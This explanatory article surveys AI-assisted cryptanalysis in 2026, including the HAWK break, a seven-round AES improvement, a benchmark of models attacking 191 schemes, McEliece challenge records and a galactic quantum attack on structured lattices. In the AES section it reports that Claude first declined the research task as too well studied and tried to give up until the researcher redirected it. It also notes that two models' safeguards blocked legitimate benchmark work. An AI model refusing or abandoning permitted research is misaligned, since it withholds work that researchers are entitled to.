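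Doubling n would restore HAWK's old security but remove much of the size and speed advantage that had attracted NIST. The attack does not apply to Falcon, a lattice signature scheme that NIST had already chosen to standardise.

### Old mathematics or recent work?

| Ingredient | Year | Age in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetries ζ → −ζ and ζ → 1/ζ | 19th century | over 100 |
| LLL | 1982 | 44 |
| Ducas's method for disguised grids | 2023 | 3 |
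| Bambury and Nguyen's extension to nearly regular grids | 2024 | 2 |
| Van Gent and Pulles's use of an automorphism | 2025 | 1 |

HAWK dates from 2022. The newest ingredient is van Gent and Pulles's paper, which appeared around May 2025, judging by its Cryptology ePrint Archive number, so the wait was a little over a year. Arguably, anybody who had V would have worked out the last step without that paper. The wait would then be about two years, or three if adapting Ducas's method also counts as part of making the connection. Whichever ingredients are counted, the wait can't be longer than HAWK's age of three and a half years, so this break can't meet the five-year test that SIKE met.

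The HAWK attack combined recent work soon after it appeared, as the attack on the knapsack system did. HAWK's own designers were the people best placed to combine it. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, a talk at a workshop on cryptographic attacks, remarks that most of the ingredients "were well known to the HAWK Team". Ducas and Pulles had written or co-written two of them. The SIKE attack used a theorem from a part of geometry that few cryptographers read, but everything recent in the HAWK attack comes from the specialist literature on the hard problem that HAWK is based on.

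People had overlooked the choice of symmetry. Straznickas and Weis trace the earlier attacks on this family of problems to a 2002 paper by Craig Gentry and Michael Szydlo, and as far as they know, all of those attacks used only complex conjugation, ζ → 1/ζ. With conjugation in place of τ, the second equation is weaker and the solutions form a lattice of 3n/2 dimensions instead of n. The attack still works but saves much less. Trying another symmetry of the same polynomials needs no fundamentally new mathematics, though proving that Ducas's method still works on the new lattice took some effort.

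Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) posted a different attack on 30 July, soon after Anthropic's, in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*. It uses quaternions and solves shortest-vector problems in dimension 3n/4 + 1, which is 385 for HAWK-512, compared with 257 for Anthropic's attack. They describe it as concurrent with Anthropic's attack and with a third one, by Hengyi Luo, which reaches the same dimension as theirs. They find it striking that all three attacks end with lattices of nearly the same shape. Their paper is 28 pages long and comes with a program, so they had probably begun it before Anthropic's announcement.

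Cong Ling, a cryptographer whose group had also been attacking HAWK, wrote on NIST's forum that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". This is true of the race to attack HAWK, but the margin may have been small, because HAWK would probably have lost part of its security that summer even without Mythos.

### How much did people steer the HAWK work?

Anthropic says that several copies of Mythos worked together in a closed computing environment with mathematical software and published papers. They first reviewed the literature extensively. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. After exchanging messages, the two agreed that they had an attack. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. By Anthropic's account, this person mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track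 of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking.

The paper's own statement is more reserved, describing most of the mathematical discoveries as "AI-assisted" and saying that the human authors mainly directed, organised and verified the work. The two accounts are compatible, but they leave open how much the directing mattered. Anthropic released the attack program. Unlike for its AES result, it released no prompts or record of the model's reasoning, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of the steering, the 60 hours and the cost. Its announcement also doesn't say how many other schemes Mythos tried and failed to break, so these figures can't show what an attack costs on average.

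Outsiders have checked the attack itself. Anthropic sent it to HAWK's designers in June, and they reviewed it before publication. They also corrected how the paper credited some of the attack's components. Straznickas and Weis say such credit is harder to get right in AI-assisted work. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers withdrew HAWK after confirming that the attack roughly halves the block size. They had known about the attack for weeks, so the withdrawal was less sudden than the dates suggest. On the day of the withdrawal, The Hacker News found no independent repetition of the HAWK-256 key recovery, but anyone with a large enough server can run the program.

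### A new fingerprint for seven-round AES

AES is the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared secret key. AES-128 puts each block of data through ten rounds of scrambling. Cryptanalysts often study versions with fewer rounds to assess the full cipher's safety margin. The second attack in Anthropic's announcement is on a seven-round version.

It improves a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker prepares an enormous table of what the middle rounds can do to a set of related inputs. They guess the parts of the key that affect the outer rounds, work inwards from the data, and look for a match in the table. In the earlier version, the attacker had to try all 256 values of an unknown byte at one stage and look up each result.

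Mythos found a fingerprint, which it named the Möbius Bridge, that is the same whichever of the 256 values is right, so the attacker can skip that guess. A simpler example shows why this is possible. If someone adds an unknown number to every entry in a list, the differences between the entries don't change, so one can look up the list by its differences without guessing the number. The AES fingerprint takes longer to compute than the values it replaces, so skipping the guess speeds up the attack by less than a factor of 256, but Mythos made up for this by reducing the work elsewhere. Anthropic puts the total speedup at between 200 and 800 times, depending on how one measures the running time.

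That is a gain of about 2^8 to 2^10, but the attack is still infeasible. It requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing under the same key, and it does not affect the full ten-round cipher. Cryptanalysts had been refining this kind of attack for years, so the result extends an active line of work rather than drawing on a neglected theorem.

Anthropic published the instructions its researcher gave, which makes the human part easier to judge than for HAWK. Claude at first declined to work on the problem because it considered AES too well studied. The researcher told it that models tend not to try because they think the task is impossible, and later suggested aiming at seven rounds. Over the next three days the researcher sent three more substantive messages, telling Claude to look for new attacks instead of simple ones, not to switch to an easier cipher, and to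 aim for something worth publishing. None of them contained any cryptography. But the researcher chose the target and twice stopped Claude from giving up on it. The announcement's phrase "almost entirely autonomously" therefore applies to the mathematics more than to the project.

The result rests largely on Anthropic's own checking, which took two of its researchers nearly a month. The company says it also asked academics whether its findings were valid, but nobody can confirm this attack by running it.

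Anthropic also described some newer attacks on weakened ciphers:

- **LEA**, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 work. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.
- **Serpent-128** has 32 rounds. Mythos found a practical attack on six of them, where the published attacks needed more than 2^70 pairs and 2^90 decryptions.

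Improvements on the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 were smaller, at less than a factor of ten. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic had not published the details of any of these attacks and was still working out how many messages the LEA attack needs. The gain on LEA would be far larger than the gain on AES, and others should be able to confirm it much more easily because the attack can be run in practice.

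### Testing five models on 191 schemes

An announcement of successes can't show how often a model fails. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea because it tests five models on the same 191 tasks. Most of the targets are former candidates in NIST competitions. Three of the paper's eight authors work at Anthropic, and the others work at universities.

In each task, the model gets the scheme's source code and has to write a program that attacks it. A separate program holds the secret key and answers only allowed queries. The model might have to recover the key, forge a message, or tell apart the encryptions of two messages. The organisers then run the attack again with new secrets. If a random guess would be right half the time, the attack has to win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which would happen by guessing about once in a thousand tries.

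The tasks include 49 schemes with a known practical break and 142 for which the organisers found no published break or knew only of attacks too slow for the test. They also made easier versions of the 142, for example with fewer rounds or shorter keys. The table shows the percentage that each model broke in at least one of two attempts.

| Model | Known practical break | Others, easiest version | Others, hardest reduced version | Others, full strength |
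|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 65.3 | 14.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5 | 22.1 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5 | 17.1 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5 | 19.3 | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7 | 35.7 | 16.9 | 8.9 |

Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, because those models' safeguards blocked the work.

The results in the last column are less impressive than they look. The models between them broke 14 schemes at full strength, but ten of those breaks relied on programming mistakes in the code that came with the scheme. Two more schemes, LIMA and DAGS, had specifications that left out something important. Only SpoC and KINDI had flaws in the design itself, and as far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either flaw before.

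**SpoC** encrypts a message and protects it against tampering. It scrambles an internal state with a fixed public operation that anyone can run backwards. If the message and its accompanying data are both empty, the 128-bit version skips its usual first scramble. An attacker who asks for the encryption of an empty message and of a one-block message can work out the whole state as it is after a single scramble, undo that scramble, and read the key from the result. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each found this attack, with the same two queries.

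**KINDI** is a system for sending secret keys. To guard against attacks, many such systems re-encrypt each message after decrypting it and check that the result matches what arrived. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time, and published a proof that it was unnecessary because only one ciphertext could lead to any given key. Mythos 5 found that small changes to a ciphertext can leave the key the same, so that claim is false. By making small changes and seeing which ones alter the key, an attacker can learn the receiver's private key.

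Neither attack needed an old theorem. The SpoC attack only requires asking what happens to an empty message, and the KINDI attack is of a well-known type. Both are good evidence that models can find flaws people have overlooked, but they are little evidence of how much neglected mathematics could be used to break cryptographic schemes.

### Recall or analysis?

For the 49 schemes with known breaks, a model may be reproducing the published attack from memory. Fluri and colleagues read the records of the successful runs and found that about 78 percent of each model's breaks exploited a flaw in the design rather than a bug in the code. But this doesn't show whether the attacks were new or recalled. Opus 4.8 reproduced a published attack on the scheme RLCE-KEM in a single run of about 100 minutes, which Fluri and colleagues attribute to recall.

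Recalling a published attack does not always enable a model to carry it out. No model broke SIKE, although Castryck and Decru's attack had been public for four years. Fluri and colleagues found that models can identify attacks this demanding more easily than they can carry them out in the time allowed. Giving the models the published paper helped less than one might expect, and it made the result worse for a scheme called pqsigRM. The paper led the model to try a computationally heavy key recovery and miss a forgery that needed much less computation, which it had found without the paper.

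The best test of recall is AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. Alex Biryukov and colleagues published an attack on its core function in May 2026, after the reported training cutoffs of all the models tested. The attack applies when someone uses the same secret with many different public starting values. They gave one method that needs about 109 of these values and a stronger one that eliminates unknowns from polynomial equations.

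GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 broke the function when they could request unlimited values. Mythos 5 and an older model, Opus 4.7, broke it with only 25 values by pairing the equations so that some terms cancel. No model found the elimination method. So some models could construct a working attack that they are unlikely to have read, and in one respect it was more efficient than the simpler published method. The results were erratic, though, because Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 failed when the number of values was unlimited.

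### Records on the McEliece challenges

Markku-Juhani Saarinen, the cryptographer at Tampere University who commented on HAWK's ingredients, has used AI models in his own attacks. In the same talk, he reported new records on a set of challenges based on the McEliece cryptosystem, which Robert McEliece proposed in 1978. The system's public key is a disguised error-correcting code that only the key's owner can decode efficiently.

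The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates ran the challenges in 2023 and 2024. By the May 2024 deadline, the hardest challenge anyone had broken was TII-83. Saarinen's attack, HOVER, recovered the keys of five others.

| Challenge | Time | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| TII-252 | 6 min 15 s | 12-core laptop |
| TII-246 | 3 min 11 s | 12-core laptop |
| TII-240 | 3 min 6 s | 12-core laptop |
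| TII-213 | 6 h 45 min | 28-processor server |
| TII-129 | 4 h 30 min | 28-processor server |

HOVER extends a key-recovery method that Hemmert published in 2026, which turns the public key into a space of matrices in which the useful combinations lie along a few secret directions. HOVER uses linear algebra to find the matrices that turn every relation among the coefficients into another such relation, rather than searching for the secret directions. These matrices form a copy of the finite field that the key's owner used to build the code. In favourable cases, their eigenvectors (the vectors that they only rescale) are the secret directions.

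The progress was smaller than the jump from 83 to 252 suggests. The number in a challenge's name measures, as a power of two, the computation needed for a crude search through all possible keys. With better attacks, a high-numbered challenge can be easier to solve than a low-numbered one. In Saarinen's results, TII-252 took six minutes on a laptop, while TII-129 took hours on a server. HOVER works only for particular parameters, and Saarinen doesn't claim that it breaks Classic McEliece, the version that became an international standard in 2026.

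He has posted the recovered keys, so others can check them without trusting his account or the model's. HOVER depends on a method published the same year, which again suggests that recent work was combined quickly.

Saarinen says he discovered HOVER through AI experiments, but does not say how the work was divided between him and the models. In an earlier project, he used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to test an attack on HAWK that Ling and others had proposed in June. The project took perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours and showed that one of the attack's assumptions was wrong. In his experience, nobody can reliably get advanced results from a single prompt, and the user has to direct the work, asking for code and tests at each step. This is much closer supervision than Anthropic describes for AES, where the researcher sent three substantive messages in three days. The difference may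 come from the models, since Saarinen did not use Mythos, or from the budget. Saarinen is also an expert who could see when a step had gone wrong, whereas Anthropic's researchers had to learn much of the cryptography afterwards.

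## Does the November 2026 attack on structured lattices rest on older results?

HAWK was only a candidate when it was broken, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA have been official NIST standards since 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Much of the move to post-quantum cryptography depends on them. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices and said that an unreleased research version of Claude had found the results. One paper describes a quantum algorithm for the kind of problem that both standards rely on for security. The algorithm is far too slow to break either standard, and it is too early to say how much of it comes from older results.

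### Equations that are slightly wrong

ML-KEM hides its secret in a list of equations with small errors in them. Take the secret numbers s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 5, and keep only remainders after division by 17. The true equations are

4s₁ + 7s₂ = 13 and 9s₁ + 2s₂ = 3,

and anyone who remembers school algebra can solve them. If the key's owner publishes 14 and 2 on the right instead, each off by one, the same algebra gives s₁ = 5 and s₂ = 4, which is wrong. With two equations an attacker can simply try all the likely errors. With 512 there are too many to try, and elimination mixes the errors together until the answer is useless.

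Oded Regev introduced this problem in 2005 and named it learning with errors, or LWE. It is a lattice problem because the error-free right-hand sides form a lattice, and the attacker has to find the lattice point closest to the published point.

In plain LWE the coefficients (4, 7, 9 and 2 in the example) are all random, so 512 equations in 512 unknowns need 262,144 of them. A structured lattice needs far fewer. It uses the same polynomials in ζ as HAWK, with n whole-number coefficients and the rule ζ^n = −1. The number n is called the degree. For n = 4, the polynomial 2 + 7ζ + ζ² + 5ζ³ gives the block

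```
 2   7   1   5
-5   2   7   1
-1  -5   2   7
-7  -1  -5   2
```

Each row is ζ times the row above it, so every number moves one place to the right, and the last one returns to the front with its sign changed. Four numbers therefore determine all sixteen, and computers can multiply by such a block very quickly. Cryptographers call LWE with a single block Ring-LWE. Module-LWE uses a small array of blocks, and the number of blocks across is its rank, r.

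ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use Module-LWE with n = 256. The smallest version of ML-KEM, ML-KEM-512, has rank 2, which gives 2 × 256 = 512 unknowns, and 1,024 numbers determine its whole table of coefficients. ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024 keep the same degree and raise the rank to 3 and 4. (The lattice that an attacker builds from such a key has about twice that rank, because it has to hold the errors as well as the secret.)

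The structure makes messages much shorter. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) gives 2,272 bytes for a key exchange with ML-KEM-768 and 64 for a modern elliptic-curve exchange. FrodoKEM, which uses plain LWE, needs about 31,000 bytes at the same security level as ML-KEM-768. But an attacker may also be able to use the structure, as the HAWK attack used the symmetries of these polynomials.

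### What the main paper claims

Ryan (2026), writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, says in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that until now the most practical attacks on structured lattices essentially ignored the structure. Anthropic claims that if n is a power of two and extremely large, a quantum computer can break a structured lattice more easily than a generic one of similar size.

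Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist, gave the running time more exactly in an update to his blog, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. For any fixed rank r, the algorithm takes n^O(log n) operations, but the number of operations also grows exponentially in some polynomial of r.

The first part of that is what "quasi-polynomial" means. A polynomial-time algorithm takes at most n^c operations for some fixed c. In a quasi-polynomial one the exponent grows with n, but only as fast as log n or a fixed power of it. This makes the algorithm slower than any polynomial one and still far faster than an exponential one when n is large. With logarithms to base 2, n^(log n) is the same as 2^((log n)²):

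| n | n^(log n) | 2^n |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2^16 | 2^16 |
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |
| 65,536 | 2^256 | 2^65,536 |

The O in n^O(log n) hides a constant in the exponent, so attacking ML-KEM, which has n = 256, would take 2^64 operations only if that constant were 1. If it were 16, to pick a value for illustration, the attack would take 2^1,024 operations at n = 256, and it would beat 2^n only once n passed about 1,900. Existing attacks already take far fewer than 2^n operations, so the new one would beat them only at a still larger n.

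The rank r adds to this. If, again for illustration, it contributes a factor of 2^(r³), doubling r from 2 to 4 raises that factor from 2^8 to 2^64.

### Where the algorithm may have come from

Just before the paper's release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the algorithm "must represent a significant advance in quantum algorithms in general", though outsiders could not yet know how it worked. Two older lines of research lead towards a result of this kind.

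One older result is the work on short generators, which broke several systems in 2014 and 2015. Those systems used structured lattices of rank 1, and by 2016 researchers had shown that a quantum computer could in theory find the generators in polynomial time. Designers who used higher ranks could reasonably treat theirs as a different problem. An algorithm that works for every fixed rank would remove much of the reason to do so.

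The other line of work turns lattice problems into the dihedral coset problem, a puzzle about quantum bits, or qubits, which can hold a mixture of 0 and 1. The solver receives many qubits, and in each one the angle between the 0 part and the 1 part is ks/N of a full turn. The solver knows N and each qubit's own label k, and wants to find the secret number s. Regev showed in 2002 that a sufficiently robust solution would also find certain short lattice vectors.

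Greg Kuperberg published a subexponential method in 2005. With N = 16, for example, combining two qubits labeled 13 and 5 and measuring one gives, half the time, a qubit labeled 13 − 5 = 8. Its angle is 8s/16, or s/2, of a turn. That is a whole number of turns if s is even and half a turn more if s is odd, so a measurement reveals the last binary digit of s. The other half of the time, the label is 13 + 5 = 18, or 2 after subtracting 16, and the solver has to keep combining. For large N, this takes a great many qubits. Kuperberg's method also requires every qubit to be correct, and Regev's reduction produces some faulty ones.

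Later work narrowed the gap. Researchers proved in 2018 that, for suitable parameters, LWE is equivalent to an extended version of this puzzle in which each sample mixes more than two values. In 2025 Bai, Jangir and colleagues built on that proof in *A quasi-poly. time quantum algorithm for EDCP over power-of-two moduli*, solving the extended version in quasi-polynomial time when N is a power of two. This did not break LWE, because their method needs quasi-polynomially many samples and the reduction from standard LWE supplies only polynomially many. In 2026 cryptographers proved that Module-LWE, with fixed rank and n a power of two, is equivalent to a structured version of the same puzzle.

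Anthropic's claim is for the same rings, also with fixed rank and in quasi-polynomial time. This similarity suggests that the new algorithm might use this approach, but does not establish that it does. Anyone using the approach would still have had to overcome the shortage of samples.

It is not yet clear whether the attack combines known tools or introduces a new idea. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* remarks that AI "appears to have helped connect ideas across previously separate areas of mathematics". That would make the attack a combination, but a consultancy's passing remark is weak evidence. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that human mathematicians have not yet independently checked the proofs. Anthropic published computer-checked versions, but only AI models have compared their formal statements with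 the papers.

The waiting time is just as uncertain. Ring-LWE dates from 2010, so the wait can't be longer than sixteen years. The wait was about a year if the algorithm depends on the 2025 result, and less if it needs the equivalence proved in 2026. If the algorithm contains an essential new idea, there was no wait. For now the attack shouldn't count for or against the five-year test that SIKE passed.

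### More than 2^1000 operations

On 16 November, Anthropic showed its results to several members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group. According to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), the group has 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They include Dan Boneh, whose survey of RSA attacks covers Wiener's attack, and the lattice specialists Chris Peikert and Vinod Vaikuntanathan.

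The group published an initial assessment on the day Anthropic released the papers. *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, summarizes it in full. Even with 2^1000 quantum operations, the new attack would come nowhere near breaking ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. The best earlier attack on ML-KEM-512 takes about 2^118 operations, by the measure that gave 2^132 for one search against HAWK-512, and even 2^118 is far out of reach. The group calls the new attack "galactic", a computer science term for an algorithm that is better in theory but needs too much computation ever to run.

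(NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives 2^1000 as the number of qubits the attack needs. The group's figure is for operations, which is a different requirement, since a machine can use the same qubits again and again. Thoughtworks speaks of billions of reliable qubits.)

The group's main concern is how security would grow if designers scaled the systems up. If they did this by increasing n, security against quantum computers would rise much more slowly than people had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead add blocks, which raises the rank, and the new algorithm does badly at higher ranks. FN-DSA, NIST's version of the Falcon signature scheme, is arguably more exposed in the long run because it has a small fixed rank and gets its higher security level by doubling n from 512 to 1,024. Ryan includes it among the standards whose strength cryptographers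 should reassess, although these values of n are also far too small for the attack to be useful.

The papers contain no new attack for ordinary computers on the lattice systems in common use. IT-Administrator mentions separate attacks of that kind on structured lattices. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic problem in logic takes exponential time to solve. These attacks are only slightly subexponential, meaning that their running time grows a little more slowly than an exponential. They did not come from Anthropic, but they add to the doubts about structured lattices.

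The group expects others to improve the quantum attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements could ever noticeably reduce the computing resources needed to break the actual standards.

### Three papers that favour unstructured lattices

Anthropic says the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the release shows how a solution to one lattice problem can help solve another and refines estimates of how well existing techniques work.

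Results like these can be evidence that a system is secure. If someone proves that any fast attack on the system would also give a fast solution to an older problem that people have failed to solve for decades, that failure becomes evidence for the system's security too. A sharper estimate of a known attack can also help if it shows that the attack needs at least as much computation as the designers assumed.

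Anthropic also reports that it found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. This is harder to interpret, because SIDH survived for a decade while most people worked on a problem that its attackers did not need to solve. A proof that connects two problems avoids that weakness once people have checked it, but a failed search is only as convincing as the effort behind it. The review group therefore asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much work each attempt took. In an op-ed on 20 November, Peikert had already asked for failed attacks to be reported, as The Block notes.

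If companies did this, large AI searches could start to provide a count of failures, which cryptography has never had. The November release is a small step in that direction because the same project produced evidence against one family of lattices and for another.

### A warning or a "nothingburger"?

Aaronson takes the result as a warning. When NIST chose its standards in 2022, he asked why it should "dance on the ledge" by relying on extra structure, when larger keys would have avoided the risk. Before the release he wrote that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". In a later, more cautious update, he wrote that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the computation needed for higher ranks.

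Anthropic takes a position between the extremes. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) quotes the company as calling the result "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future". Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available.

The word "nothingburger" in the headline comes from Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure firm and thought the affair had scared people for no reason. Vaikuntanathan told NPR that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more". Knodel (2026) argues more generally in *How to Respond Not if but When* that weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break a system built on it.

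They are right about today's keys, and nobody in the expert group disputes this. The important disagreement is about what comes next, and earlier cases support both sides. The early attacks on unbalanced variants of SIDH did not affect SIKE, but in 2022 an attack that used the same published points differently broke it. By contrast, Weil descent has never threatened the elliptic curves in common use.

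By a rough calculation, if the new attack took n^(c log n) operations regardless of rank, it would take 2^(64c) operations at n = 256, so c would have to be below about 1.8 to beat the existing 2^118. The attack would therefore need very good constants as well as a much weaker dependence on rank. Small refinements seem unlikely to achieve this. Another new idea might, but nobody can put a reliable probability on that.

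The review group recommends that people who use the standards continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Ryan warns that hurrying to replace keys would be riskier than leaving them alone. He noted on 1 December that NIST had not yet commented.

The group recommends using the highest security level an application can support, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. About 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, already uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older algorithm. The older algorithm would still protect that traffic if someone found a way to break ML-KEM on an ordinary computer, but it would not help against the November attack, because any quantum computer able to run the attack could easily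 break the older algorithm too. Protecting against the attack would require a second post-quantum system that does not use structured lattices. The group wants NIST to standardise more of these systems, even if they are less efficient.

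## What slows the step from a claimed attack to an accepted one?

David Jao, a co-inventor of SIDH, accepted the attack on it the day the news reached NIST's mailing list. By 1 December, no independent mathematician had checked the proofs behind the November attack on structured lattices. The main difference is that anybody could run the attack on SIDH.

### Attacks that anyone can run

To test a key-recovery program, someone makes a new key pair, gives the program only the public key, and checks whether it returns a working private key. The program can't succeed by luck, and the tester doesn't need to understand why it works. The attack on HAWK-256 passes this kind of test. Anthropic says that finding, developing and verifying the whole HAWK attack took about 60 hours.

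A successful run proves only that the attack works at the size tested. The figures for HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 depend on a proof and on estimates of the computation required, which HAWK's designers, who were familiar with the mathematics, had at least four weeks to review before publication. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Daan van Gent thinks his earlier work with Ludo Pulles was one modest step short of the attack.

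The attack on seven-round AES takes about 2^89 cipher operations, or about 20 million years at a trillion per second, so nobody can run it. Anthropic tested it in pieces instead. The Hacker News describes code that recovers the full key of a smaller AES-like cipher with a 24-bit key. For the real cipher, the code measures the work for individual table entries and guesses, and Anthropic projects the total from those measurements.

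Mythos produced the idea for the AES attack within a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Their several hundred hours of work included learning the cryptography and preparing the paper, so specialists might have been faster.

The AES improvement is also hard to confirm because it is small enough that an overlooked factor of a few hundred would cancel it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog Cryptography Engineering that the speedup may or may not survive once someone works out all the details, and concluded that "verifiability is now the bottleneck".

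### Testing the Guessing Game

On 25 June 2026, a month before Anthropic's announcement, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) proposed a much stronger attack in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*. The attack, which they called a "guessing game", would recover HAWK's private key in polynomial time if four heuristic assumptions from number theory held. They found these assumptions plausible but hadn't tested them, so they did not claim that HAWK was broken.

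The attacker disguises the public key again with a random matrix, which gives a new description of the same lattice. Each description leads to a problem about quaternions, and a few of these problems are unusually easy. The attacker keeps trying new matrices until one gives an easy problem. Each try takes polynomial time, so the attack is fast as long as the number of tries doesn't grow too quickly. Nelson and colleagues estimated that this number grows roughly like n³, where n is the degree of HAWK's polynomials.

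A problem is easy when a certain ideal is principal. An ideal is a set of numbers closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the ring, and it is principal if it consists of all the multiples of a single number. Heuristic 4 was based on a count of about n possible ideals. Under this heuristic, if one of them is principal, the ideal that comes up is principal with probability at least about 1/n.

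Saarinen tested this attack with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models extracted the steps from the paper and implemented them one at a time in SageMath. He checked the pieces with unit tests and a toy version of HAWK. After two days he could measure how often an attempt passed the stages covered by Heuristics 3 and 4.

| n | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Typical class number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
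| 8 | 2,467 | 17 | 0.69% | 242 |
| 16 | 51 | 0 | 0% | 87,330 |

The class number in the last column is the number of kinds of ideal in the attack's number field. Principal ideals are one kind, so if the attack produces an ideal of a random kind, the chance that it is principal is 1 divided by the class number. This predicts about 10 successes for n = 8, where Saarinen saw 17, and one success in tens of thousands of attempts for n = 16.

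Finding no successes in 51 attempts at n = 16 is weak evidence by itself, because that would happen about 70 percent of the time even if the success rate had stayed at 0.69 percent. The class numbers are more informative. When n doubled, the typical class number grew by a factor of about 360, whereas n³ would have grown by a factor of 8. Saarinen suggests that the class number grows like n raised to a multiple of n. For illustration, n^(n/4) is 65,536 when n = 16 and 2^1152 when n = 512, as in HAWK-512.

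The mistake was to leave fractional ideals out of the count. In the Gaussian integers, for example, only one ordinary ideal has norm 1, the whole ring, but infinitely many fractional ideals do, such as the set of multiples of (3 + 4i)/5.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledged on 30 June, five days after posting, that their algorithm appears to take more than polynomial time. They credited discussions with Saarinen and with Daniel Apon, the former NIST cryptographer who had doubted SIKE. They reported that independent experiments had supported the other three heuristics. Saarinen (2026) released his code and data for *HAWK “Guessing Game” is not Polynomial-Time* on 5 July.

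A test at n = 8 alone might have seemed to confirm the attack, because about one attempt in 145 succeeded. Small experiments are therefore most useful when they cover several sizes and measure the quantity the claim depends on.

### Errors found by reading

**Chen's algorithm for learning with errors.** On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a quantum algorithm that would solve learning with errors (LWE) in polynomial time when the errors are small enough compared with the modulus. The same day, D P (2024) asked on NIST's public forum whether the algorithm was valid, in a post titled *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*. The first people to reply put the parameters of the future standards into Chen's formulas. Divesh Aggarwal objected that checking the proof mattered more than getting "overjoyed with the resulting inequalities".

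Nigel Smart, who broke trace-one curves in the 1990s, also studied the conditions. In *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, he first concluded that the algorithm did not apply to ML-KEM or ML-DSA but seemed to apply to BGV, a system for computing on encrypted data. Two days later, after corresponding with Chen, he decided it did not apply to BGV either.

None of this exposed the actual error, which was in the ninth step of the quantum algorithm. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick found it independently. By 19 April, nine days after posting the paper, Chen had announced that he didn't know how to fix it, and nobody has fixed it since.

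In May 2026, Ming-Xing Luo of Southwest Jiaotong University claimed that a quantum computer with about 1,400 reliable qubits could break ML-KEM, Falcon, HAWK and the older lattice system NTRU. Marin Ivezic, a security consultant, and Jasmine Sandler, a cryptographer, reviewed the argument. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (Ivezic, 2026) lists several errors, one of which invalidates the attack on ML-KEM.

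Luo's method builds a matrix from the public key and works with its determinant. A simplified version with the earlier LWE example, whose published right-hand sides were 14 and 2, shows the problem:

```
4  7  14
9  2   2
0  0   1
```

The determinant is 4·2 − 7·9 = −55. Only the 14 and the 2 depend on the secret, and changing them leaves the determinant at −55. An attack that uses only the determinant can't reveal which secret the owner chose.

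By 25 May, eight days after Luo posted the final part, Apon had confirmed this flaw, and Thomas Espitau, who had co-written a paper Luo relied on, had confirmed that the paper does not contain a result Luo credited to it. Luo had not tested the method even on toy keys small enough for an ordinary computer. Such a test would probably have exposed the problem.

**Simon's algorithm for the dihedral coset problem.** Daniel Simon's 1994 quantum algorithm inspired Peter Shor's, which threatens RSA, so cryptographers took Simon seriously when he announced another in early August 2026. The new algorithm would solve the dihedral coset problem in polynomial time, whereas Kuperberg's method takes subexponential time. Combined with known reductions, it would also solve important lattice problems. Simon labelled the paper a preliminary draft and only sketched several of its proofs.

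*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how Apon, Daniel Bernstein, Sam Jaques, Elena Kirshanova and Simon himself checked the claim on a public Discord server. By 9 August they had found problems in two lemmas. The proof of Lemma 4 replaced a sum that could be negative with a quantity that could not, so it failed to rule out the case in which the algorithm always gives the wrong answer. Apon later produced a one-page counterexample to Simon's defence of Lemma 3.

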